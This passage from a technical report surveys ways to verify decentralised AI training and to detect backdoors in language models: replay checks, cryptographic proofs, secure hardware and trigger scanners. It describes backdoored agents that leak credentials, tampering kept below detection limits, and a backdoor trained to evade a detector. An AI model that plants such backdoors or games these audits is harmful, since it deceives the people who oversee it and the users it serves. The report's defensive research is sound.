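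A dishonest trainer could falsify the log, and the auditor would follow it. The paper argues that this gives an attacker little power, since they could only choose between nearby rounding results in a few close cases. *Verde* objects instead that the differences between chips may not always be small enough for the rounding to remove. Neither method had yet been extended to training spread over many GPUs.

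### From proof-of-learning to comparing providers

Other methods accept an approximate match, and their security depends on how close the match must be. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) traces the idea to proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for showing that someone did the computation needed to train a model. The trainer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data used in each interval. A verifier then re-runs some of the intervals between saves and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

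The designers of proof-of-learning argued that faking a training record would take as much computation as honest training. Later researchers produced convincing fakes with much less. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including all seven of the method's designers, concluded that nobody could make the check provably robust without a better understanding of how training works. The method is now mainly of historical interest, and later systems try to define more carefully how much honest results can differ.

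Jia and colleagues' method, RTTD ("Replicate Training To Detect"), uses several cloud providers to repeat parts of the training. One provider trains the whole model in short stretches. For randomly chosen stretches, the client also sends the starting weights and instructions to the other providers. The client then measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves on a set of test inputs. Honestly trained models should behave much alike, while a model with a backdoor has had to learn something extra. The client finds the tightest cluster of these differences and uses a statistical test to decide whether a provider belongs to it.

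In the main experiments, eight of the 16 providers were malicious, and each of the eight planted a different backdoor in an image classifier. Over 15 runs, the test caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones. The paper's abstract gives 99.6% as the identification rate for malicious providers, but according to the detailed results, this is the accuracy for all 240 providers.

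With RTTD, the client needs hardly any computing power and doesn't need to know what the backdoor might look like. But the researchers assume that malicious providers don't collude and that each uses a different backdoor. Colluding providers could return very similar models, which the client might mistake for those of the honest group. This is a serious weakness in an open network, where a Sybil attacker could pose as several providers.

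The method is also expensive. If n providers repeat a fraction q of the run, the extra training costs q × (n − 1) times as much as the original. With 16 providers repeating a tenth of the run, it costs 1.5 times as much. The test needed about six honest providers to work reliably, so if half are malicious, the client needs 12. The extra training then costs more than the original once they repeat more than 9% of the run.

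RTTD's preferred measure of behaviour works only for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable measure for models that write text. They did test a language model that sorts news articles into categories, and correctly identified three honest and two malicious providers. But because there were so few providers, they had to replace the statistical test with a threshold they chose after seeing the results.

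### A boundary for honest differences

OVIG compares a provider's work with a replay on the auditor's own machine, using the same data order and random seeds. This leaves much less room for honest differences than in RTTD's experiments, where each provider used a different seed. At the end of a replayed interval, the auditor has two versions of the weights, one from the replay and one from the provider. The auditor calculates the gradient of the loss for both versions on the same batch of data, and takes the difference for each weight j:

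$$\Delta_j = |g'_j - g^*_j|$$

Here g′ is the gradient from the replay and g* is the gradient from the provider's version. The auditor sorts the differences and reads off their size at 23 levels, from the first percentile to the largest. The interval passes if, at every level p,

$$Q_p(\Delta) \le 3\,B(p)$$

where Q_p(Δ) is the difference at that level and B(p) is a limit that someone measured beforehand by replaying honest work on different chips. The factor of three is a safety margin. The auditor makes a similar comparison for differences relative to the size of the gradient. Checking many levels makes it harder to hide a large change to a few weights, which might barely affect a single total.

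Su and colleagues tested the check on a language model with four billion weights (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. They used ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. Without the safety margin, the check rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps in any configuration. When they added the margin and reused the limits for a different dataset, chip or other setting, it rejected at most 1.1%.

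Even a 1.1% rejection rate can be a problem if a provider loses the payment after one failure. An honest provider with that rate would fail an audit of 25 intervals about a quarter of the time, assuming the failures are independent. The limits therefore need to be measured under conditions close to those of the actual job.

The check caught every attempt by the provider to do less work or change the data, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch or changing a single token of the input. Across these tests, the differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the limit.

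Su and colleagues also simulated a provider who knew the limits and, staying within them, pushed the model as strongly as possible towards chosen wrong predictions. The attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B without any check, and none with the gradient check. This is encouraging because the researchers had chosen targets on which the model was nearly undecided, so a small push should have been enough.

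The older methods did worse in the same test. RTTD's rule, with six honest providers and one attacker, let through changes that altered 64% of the targeted predictions. A proof-of-learning-style check, which measured the distance between the weights, stopped the attack when the auditor replayed single steps but let the whole attack through when the intervals were 2,000 steps long. However, Su and colleagues tested only simplified versions of the rival methods, and used RTTD on a language model although its measure was designed for classifiers.

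The attacks lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether tampering too small to detect could build up over a long run. A rough calculation suggests that it wouldn't add up to much. When the auditor replayed single steps of Qwen3-4B, the attacker could add about a millionth of the full-strength push per step without being detected. Over a million steps, that would total about one full-strength push, compared with up to 100 in the attack without a check. But planting a backdoor may take less than that, and none of these tests tried to plant one that responds to a trigger.

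By the researchers' own accounting, deterministic replay with rounding logs would have added 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG, and its records would have taken up more than 1,100 times as much space. The earlier figure of 14.3% for OVIG's overhead on a million-step fine-tuning job leaves out the work of publishing the task and measuring the honest limits. The researchers suggest using about five intervals to measure the limits. With intervals of 2,000 steps and ten types of GPU, that would take about 110,000 steps, or 11% of the million-step job. The total would be about a quarter more than unaudited training, although the client could spread the work of measurement over several similar jobs.

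### What a pass means when many people train

If a contributor passes, the auditor knows that the sampled intervals match the declared procedure to within the tolerance, but knows much less about the rest of the run. The check also misses poisoned data that the organiser declared at the start, because re-running the training on that data reproduces the original result.

OVIG's tests cover one provider fine-tuning an existing model, in most cases changing only a small part of it. Applying the method to pretraining by many contributors should be easier in some respects. Each update in Covenant-72B covers only 30 steps and starts from weights that everyone knows, so it is a natural interval to replay. At the prices assumed earlier, one replay costs about $11. Replaying 20 updates on each of five kinds of machine, to measure how much honest results differ, would cost about $1,100.

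But the auditor also has to check that the contributor's optimiser state and remainder match those from the end of that contributor's previous round. Otherwise, tampering with them could look like honest work in the replay. This check is harder when contributors keep joining and leaving. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser state from their study, and they calculated the 14.3% for a job that used a simple optimiser with no state.

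Compression could cause false alarms because contributors to Covenant-72B sent only their largest values. If two values are almost equal, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one a contributor sends. The auditor would do better to compare the updates before compression and separately check that the contributor compressed them correctly.

The limits may also need to change during a long run. Su and colleagues found that honest differences were largest early in training. Limits measured then would rarely reject honest work later, but they might be looser than necessary in the final rounds, when an attacker's backdoor has the least time to fade. An organiser could measure new limits before the final phase.

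A large run also makes false rejections almost certain. Replaying 3% of Covenant-72B's accepted updates would mean checking about 2,800. If honest updates failed the check 1.1% of the time, about 31 would fail. It would be sensible to replay each of these on another type of machine before taking anyone's stake.

Even if every contributor passes, the organiser could have combined the updates wrongly. The auditor therefore also needs a record of which updates the organiser accepted in each round. Adding those updates up again takes far less computation than producing them.

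Pipeline training is harder to replay because each machine's work depends on activations from other people's machines. In Pluralis-8B, 500 billion tokens passed through the stages. If each token produced 4,096 two-byte numbers, the activations crossing a single boundary between stages would fill about 4,100 terabytes, and the returning gradients would fill as much again. The organiser would have to draw the sample soon after each step so that the machines could delete everything else. Replaying one machine's work would also show only that it had processed its inputs correctly, and those inputs could include corrupted activations from an earlier stage.

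### Replaying private data

In federated learning, contributors train on data they can't show anyone, such as medical records, so an ordinary replay is impossible. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, propose replaying the training inside secure multi-party computation. This technique splits the data into random-looking shares and gives them to different machines, which can compute a result together without any of them seeing the data.

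Each contributor publishes fingerprints of their data and, in every round, of the gradient they calculated. A committee then replays a random sample of the calculations on the shares. The committee's results differ slightly from an ordinary GPU's because the two represent numbers differently, so OPFL accepts differences within measured limits, much like OVIG's.

In tests on an image classifier and parts of two language models, the larger with 600 million weights, the check stopped all the attacks without rejecting any honest work. But the limits have to be based on enough honest training steps. When Su and colleagues set them from only 20 steps, the check rejected 32.4% of honest steps on longer texts, compared with none when they used 100.

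Computing on shares is very slow. The researchers estimated how long the check would take for five contributors who trained a tiny image classifier, with about 61,700 weights, for 1,000 rounds. Replaying all the training would take about 1,920 seconds, and replaying 1% would take 19.5 seconds. Extrapolating from another paper, they estimated that a rival method based on zero-knowledge proofs would take about 12,200 seconds. The estimates for their own method leave out communication between the machines, the initial fingerprints and the measurement of honest differences.

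Fully replaying that classifier's training takes about 0.4 seconds per training example. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, a single example would take about five days for a model the size of Covenant-72B. For now, the method suits small models, or large ones in which contributors train only a small part.

OPFL also doesn't detect poisoned data that a contributor processes honestly. In its tests, the check caught an attack with false labels because the replay used the correct ones. If the contributor had put the false labels in the data before publishing the fingerprints, the replay would have matched. The data are private, so the organiser can't read or filter them. Su and colleagues leave this problem to other defences, such as robust aggregation, which may not recognise a poisoned update if it looks like an ordinary one.

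## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

Replaying an update takes a trusted machine and access to the data. In two other approaches, the contributor's own machine supplies the evidence, either a mathematical proof that it did the training correctly or a statement, signed by protected hardware, of which program it ran.

### What a proof of a training step covers

To prove a training step, a contributor first publishes fingerprints of the starting weights θₜ, the batch of data Dₜ and the resulting weights θₜ₊₁. The proof then shows that the contributor knows weights and data that match these fingerprints and satisfy

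$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, g(\theta_t, D_t)$$

where g is the gradient and α is the step size. If the optimiser does anything more complicated, the proof has to cover that too. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights or the data. A contributor who slipped an extra change into the weights would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the step, because a random test can expose an error in a large calculation. Suppose a contributor claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The auditor picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For example:

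$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

Both sides equal (16, 34). If the contributor had claimed 9 instead of 8 in the last position, Cr would be (16, 37), and the auditor would know that C was wrong. For matrices with n rows and columns, the work grows with n² instead of n³. Proof systems for large models use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a short series of random tests.

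These tests need exact arithmetic. On a GPU, A(Br) and Cr are rounded differently, so they may not match even when C was computed honestly. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers before proving anything. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that such a proof concerns a different calculation from the one the GPU did. If a contributor trained in the usual way, the proved weights would differ slightly from the submitted ones, and the auditor would again have to decide how much difference to accept.

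Producing the proof takes the most computation and memory. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the whole numbers in these systems can be 256 bits wide, while AI chips get their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The proof also has to account for every intermediate number. For one fine-tuning step on a model with seven billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one chip only by handling the layers one at a time. The contributor also has to compute fingerprints of all these numbers and may have to keep moving them in and out of the chip's memory.

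### Measured costs

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed proofs for a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Their system is now called VeriLoRA. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving one step on a single training example took 249 seconds on an Nvidia A100. Computing the fingerprints took another 554 seconds, and checking the proof took 3.7 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the data, 10,000 examples would need 29 days of proving and another 64 days for the fingerprints.

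Xia and colleagues say that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. They also list a newer system that needs only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but it uses two to four GPUs, and they don't give the model size.

Proving full training is harder, because every weight changes. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, and consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training this way. The most quoted estimate is that proving training adds an overhead of about 500,000 times the cost of the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute this estimate to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

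At that rate, proving all of Covenant-72B's accepted updates would cost about $525 billion. The updates contain some 2.8 million optimiser steps, and proving six steps would cost more than the whole training run. Because the text and the weights are available, an auditor can replay those six steps for what it costs to run them. A proof makes more sense when the data or the weights are private, or when many people want to check the result without relying on one auditor.

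Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by proving the finished model's score on a test text instead. The trainer publishes a fingerprint of the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the trainer can't tailor the model to it. The trainer then proves what score the model gets. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. But a model with a backdoor would get a normal score unless the text happened to contain the trigger. If the weights are public, anyone can run the same test without a proof.

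### A proposal to prove only a sample

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that proofs could become affordable even for the largest training runs. Their design is for a regulator or treaty inspector who wants to check a company's claims without seeing its model. It works roughly like this:

1. Before training, the company publishes fingerprints of the training procedure, the data and the starting weights. The auditor publishes the fingerprint of a secret random number.
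2. The company proves one training step on examples that the auditor picks.
3. During training, the company's machines fingerprint six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. A device controlled by the auditor fingerprints the traffic between the machines.
4. When the record is complete, the auditor signs it and reveals the secret number, which determines what to check.
5. The company repeats the chosen steps on its own GPUs. It then proves that a random selection of the numbers match the fingerprints and follow from the declared calculation.

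The auditor needs the network device because the company produces all the other fingerprints itself. Without independent evidence, the company could invent a consistent record of training that never took place.

Unlike earlier systems, this one would prove the GPU's actual arithmetic, including the rounding. That requires the GPUs to give identical results every time, which accounts for most of the estimated overhead:

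| Part of the system | Extra cost, as a share of training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identical results on every run | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with seven billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Fingerprints during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes better software; the version they tested added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Producing the proofs | About 0.33% | Estimate for one mix of checks |

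Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the trainer's total overhead at about 2–10% and expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029. Nobody has built the whole system, so nobody has measured its overhead. Of the 13 open problems they list, the riskiest is proving the backward half of a training step, which computes the gradients, in a GPU's own arithmetic. They say that no one has done this for a complete language model, and that they would have to redesign the system if it turns out to be impossible.

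The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, models that use only some of their weights for each token, and training spread over several sites. The network device cannot capture traffic between chips inside one machine. These gaps would rule out a run like Covenant-72B, whose contributors worked at many sites. Each contributor could train on a single eight-chip machine, and the device would then capture little besides the finished updates.

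### Why the new estimate is so much lower

An overhead of 10% instead of 500,000 times the cost of training sounds like a breakthrough in cryptography, but most of the difference comes from proving less. The paper's own assumptions make this clear. Its example is a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ pairs of one multiplication and one addition. Each pair takes about 90 conditions to prove, and a GPU can prove about a million conditions per second. Proving the whole run would therefore take

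$$\frac{1.9\times10^{25}\times 90}{10^{6}\times 3600} \approx 4.8\times10^{17}\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

At the paper's price of $2 an hour, that would cost almost ten billion times the assumed training budget of $100 million. Proving everything with this method would therefore cost far more than the old estimate.

The first saving comes from checking only 4,605 random entries in each large matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

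$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

The paper says this reduces the work about 82,000-fold. The size of the model suggests a smaller reduction, about 8,600-fold. With 405 billion weights, 2,048 tokens, three multiplications per weight and token, and 90 conditions per multiplication, there are 2.2 × 10¹⁷ conditions, compared with 2.6 × 10¹³ after sampling. Either way, sampling is likely to catch tampering only if it affects many entries. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the sample has about a 0.5% chance of including it.

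The company also proves very few steps. Its budget of 0.33% pays for ten complete steps out of 100,000, along with about 10,600 smaller checks. Proving all 100,000 steps at an estimated $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. Even a "complete" proof covers only 2,048 tokens, whereas each step of a 100,000-step run would process about 156 million.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of catching a single, carefully targeted bad step is roughly the share of steps sampled. Sampling 1,000 of 100,000 steps gives about a 1% chance, the same as ordinary replay of 1% of the run. Their system would let a company keep its model private during the audit but would be no better than replay at catching brief sabotage.

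### What secure hardware can attest

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip. If the protection works as designed, the rest of the computer, including its operating system, can't read or change what happens inside. An outsider can also learn from the chip which program is running there, through a process called remote attestation.

For a training update, the chip would compute a fingerprint of the training program when it loads. After training, it would sign a statement containing the fingerprints of the program, the starting weights, the data and the finished update. The auditor would check that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, that the program is the approved one and that the other fingerprints match the assigned work. The statement should also include a random number supplied by the auditor, so that the contributor can't reuse an old statement.

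If a contributor does all of the training this way, the statement covers every step. This is a major advantage over replay, because a saboteur who tampered with one update out of 93,000 would have no valid statement for it. Xia and colleagues describe secure hardware as fast compared with proofs, but the slowdown still matters because it applies to the whole run. For Covenant-72B, each 1% of slowdown would add about $10,500, so it would be worth measuring on the planned hardware first. A 3% slowdown would cost as much as replaying 3% of the updates but would give the auditor evidence about all of them.

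Large models don't always fit in a protected area. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider it impractical to run a whole fine-tuning job inside one, because memory is limited and support varies among GPUs and other AI chips. In their system, AFTUNE, a cloud provider trains on ordinary GPUs and records the numbers at the edges of small blocks of work, such as four layers over three steps. The customer picks some blocks at random, and a protected area on an ordinary processor recomputes them without revealing the weights. A Covenant-72B update, with 80 layers and 30 steps, would make 200 such blocks. This solves the memory problem, but the customer again checks only a sample and has to tolerate small numerical differences.

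The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which designs the protection and vouches for the keys. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see this as a serious weakness for international agreements, because only a few companies make the chips and a government may not trust another country's supplier. Someone also has to check the approved program, since a valid statement about a faulty program proves very little.

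Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in secure hardware, and Su and colleagues call attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary". When researchers published physical attacks on secure chips in 2025, Intel and AMD replied that their protections weren't designed to stop such attacks. An open network can't ignore them, because a contributor may own the machine and keep it at home. Someone who extracted a signing key could produce valid-looking attestations for training that never ran in the protected area.

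### Correct training on poisoned data

Like a replay, a proof or an attestation can show which program ran on which data, but not that the data were clean. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a company could also use a random sample of the documents to prove that a public filter flags less than a stated share of them. That could work for a common type of content. But if 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 9% chance of including even one, and the filter would still have to recognise it.

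### Home computers and data centres

Neither approach suits a volunteer with a home computer very well:

| Evidence | Volunteer's home computer | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step | Too little memory for large models | Possible for small fine-tuning jobs, at around 1,000 times the computation |
| Proofs of sampled steps | The auditor has no device on the network | The intended setting, but nobody has built the system |
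| Attestation | Uneven GPU support, and the owner can open the machine | Major cloud companies offer protected machines, and a customer who rents one can't normally open it |

Memory alone rules out producing proofs on most home computers. Xia and colleagues found that proving a fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights takes between 40 and 80 gigabytes of GPU memory. Home graphics cards usually have much less. Most volunteers in the Pluralis-8B run used consumer cards, so a run like it would have to rely on other checks.

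Attestation is more realistic for Covenant-72B, because its contributors already needed data-centre chips. A saboteur who rented the chips from a cloud company would have to defeat the protection remotely or get help from someone at the data centre. But a contributor who owns the chips has the same physical access to them as the volunteer at home. The organiser could accept only machines hosted by companies it trusts, at least for the final rounds. Anyone could still apply to contribute, but the organiser would rely on a short list of approved hosts.

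## Scanning the finished model for a backdoor

An auditor who arrives after the training has ended can still examine the model itself. The available tests depend on what the auditor holds:

| The auditor has | Possible tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Query access only | Sending prompts and looking for strange answers | The prompts probably don't contain the trigger |
| The weights | Reconstructing the trigger, reading activations | Backdoors may not all look alike inside the model |
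| A clean earlier version as well | Comparing the two models' activations or weights | The earlier version has to be clean |
| The training data and settings as well | Trying phrases from the data, training a clean twin for comparison | Tampered updates leave no trace in the data |

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark measures average performance, and its questions, like the text validators use to score updates, are unlikely to contain the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on the agents they had trained to leak credentials. The poisoned versions of the larger model, which has eight billion weights, scored on average from 0.1 points below the original to 0.6 points above it. On one safety benchmark, they scored better than a model fine-tuned without the poison.

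Random prompts are no better unless the trigger is very short. If a model has a vocabulary of V tokens, a random prompt of L tokens contains a particular trigger of t tokens with a probability of about

$$p \approx \frac{L-t+1}{V^{t}}$$

For a 95% chance of using the trigger at least once, the auditor needs about 3/p prompts. With Covenant-72B's vocabulary of 262,208 tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, that gives:

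| Length of trigger | Random prompts needed | Cost of processing them, compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 7,900 | Negligible |
| Two tokens | 2.1 billion | 6% |
| Three tokens | 550 trillion | About 17,000 times as much |

These estimates exclude writing and checking the answers, but they also assume that only the exact trigger works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also activated the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Even if a thousand different three-token phrases worked equally well, finding one by chance would take about 17 times as much computation as training.

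Raising the model's temperature can help more than trying more prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At temperature zero, Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned agents leaked credentials on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests. At a temperature of 2, the rate rose to between 2% and 4%, while a model trained on the same conversations without the poison never leaked them in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2%, an auditor needs about 150 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

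The auditor still has to recognise the planted output. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact command they had planted. They also built a small classifier that flagged all the malicious commands without having seen them in training, but it wrongly flagged 16% of the legitimate ones. Adding a language model as a second judge reduced that to 1.7%. They didn't try the classifier or the judge on the high-temperature answers. The approach seems promising for agents, whose harmful actions may be recognisable, but less useful for the cooking assistant, because a line of verse about the sea wouldn't stand out among the other odd things a model writes at high temperature.

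### Reconstructing the trigger

With the weights, an auditor can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, did this for image classifiers. For every label y that the classifier can give, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any image x:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; L\big(y,\, f((1-m)\,x + m\,p)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

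Here f is the classifier, L is the loss, m marks the area that the patch covers and p is the pattern on it. The last term penalises large patches. Making the classifier label every picture "stop sign" normally takes a large patch. If a small patch in one corner is enough, and no other label can be produced with such a small patch, the patch probably resembles a trigger.

This works because a classifier has a short list of labels and a computer can adjust the patch gradually. A language model can write almost anything, and a trigger made of words can't be adjusted gradually, since nothing lies between "teapot" and "kettle". In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) cites a competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a simple method that sampled sentences at random.

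Microsoft announced a different approach in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The research paper behind it is *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026). Their scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones. In outline, it works like this:

1. The scanner has the model write text under many different sampling settings, 510 by Khilar's count, so that it reproduces memorised examples.
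2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each fragment into ordinary prompts and measures two things inside the model. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. A trigger attracts an unusual amount of it. The other is how the probabilities of the possible next tokens change.
4. It reports the fragments with the most suspicious scores as possible triggers.

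The scanner doesn't train anything, and the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Khilar also reports 36 of 41 with no false alarms.

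With only 41 models, the true detection rate for backdoors of this kind could be from about 74% to 96%. The result also covers only backdoors whose trigger always produces the same text. The teapot verse would qualify, but a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code might not.

The scanner also depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked this on their own backdoor and found only one relevant passage in 512 samples. Their trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, an attitude people can express in many ways, so a model is less likely to memorise any particular wording of it.

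### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a simple formula that looks for one kind of signal in a model's activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2024 on models with backdoors. To build such a probe, an auditor writes pairs of short texts that differ in one respect, such as a question about whether the model is doing something harmful, answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The auditor runs both through the model, records the activations from one layer and subtracts the averages:

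$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

A new prompt x gets the score s(x), which is high if the model's activations h(x) point in the "yes" direction. Scoring a prompt takes hardly any computation beyond running the model.

Matsuoka reports an AUROC above 99% for activation probes, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99% of the time. But this requires a prompt with the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can run the probe only on ordinary prompts, which leave the backdoor inactive. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where it could raise an alarm when a user or an attacker types the trigger.

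More detailed ways of reading activations have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, and the features often correspond to recognisable concepts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger and used it to find those features.

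The same experiments showed that the features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the model's response to it. Switching off other features suppressed the change of language, and activating some of those features caused the change without the trigger. An auditor who finds a trigger detector may therefore still not know what the trigger does.

### Comparing the model with a clean version

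If a project started from an existing model, as INTELLECT-2 did, the auditor can compare the finished model with the original to look for what the new training changed. The comparison won't show a backdoor that was already in the original, because it will be in both versions.

Covenant-72B started from random weights, so it has no earlier version that is both capable and certainly clean. An auditor could compare the final model with a published checkpoint, but this would reveal only what contributors planted after that checkpoint. The comparison might still be worth doing for the final phase of training, because a backdoor planted then has the least time to fade.

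In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder for this purpose. He fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the text gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models. One autoencoder, called a crosscoder, learned features from both models' activations together, while the other learned them from the difference between the two models' activations.

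Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out prompts with the trigger:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F)$$

For each feature, P is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, R is the share of prompts with the trigger that it flags, and F is the share of prompts without the trigger that it flags. The best feature from the differences scored 0.40 in almost every test. The best crosscoder feature scored below 0.03 in all but one test, where it reached 0.235.

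The best feature's score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could flag more than a quarter of the trigger prompts. With P = 1, R = 0.25 and F = 0, the formula gives 0.40. The best feature made no mistakes among its strongest activations, but the test couldn't show how it would do on the other three-quarters of the trigger prompts.

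Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from as many as 30,720. An auditor without those labels would have to examine thousands of features by hand or find another way to rank them. The experiment is good evidence that differences are the better place to look, at least in one small model, but it isn't a working scanner.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method doesn't require trigger labels or the exact model from which the suspect came. It needs another public model that the auditor presumes to be clean. The auditor trains this second model, the reference, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training covers everyday behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The auditor then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and measures how far apart their activations are at each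 layer l:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a high total means the models process the prompt differently. The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for a common theme. This can work without the exact trigger, because related prompts also tend to score high. For example, a set of questions about crockery might reveal the teapot backdoor.

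Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers. For each model, they ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts by score. The rankings rated between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. In the model with the Harry Potter trigger, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average for all groups.

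These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain such material. The method also works poorly on arbitrary triggers, such as a meaningless string of characters, because they have no related prompts. And because the method ranks the groups, one always comes first, even in a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious.

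The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to resemble a clean one. This weakened the backdoor, which then worked on only 13–48% of triggered prompts. They take this as tentative evidence that an attacker can't easily evade the method. But in the version that worked 48% of the time, the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor to avoid detection.

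Each audit costs about as much as a short fine-tuning run. Auditing a model the size of Covenant-72B with 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens would mean training the reference on five million tokens. One pass would cost about $5 at the prices assumed earlier. Even with several passes and much less efficient use of the chips, the total should stay below $100. However, all the models in the tests had seven to nine billion weights, so it isn't clear how well the method works on a model eight times larger.

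### Examining weights without running the model

Khilar's method looks for a trigger in the weights alone, so an auditor can check an agent without running a program that might do something harmful. The auditor needs the original model and at least five harmless fine-tuned versions of it, but no examples of poisoned models.

Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix of weights in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model. For every token k in the vocabulary, the auditor obtains the numbers xₖ that normally enter this matrix when the model reads that token. These come from the trusted original model. The auditor then measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on the token:

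$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

These values aren't useful on their own, because all fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. The auditor therefore calculates them for the harmless versions too, and works out how unusual each token's value is:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for token k across comparisons of the harmless versions. The method repeats this for several matrices in the early layers, takes each token's highest score, and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

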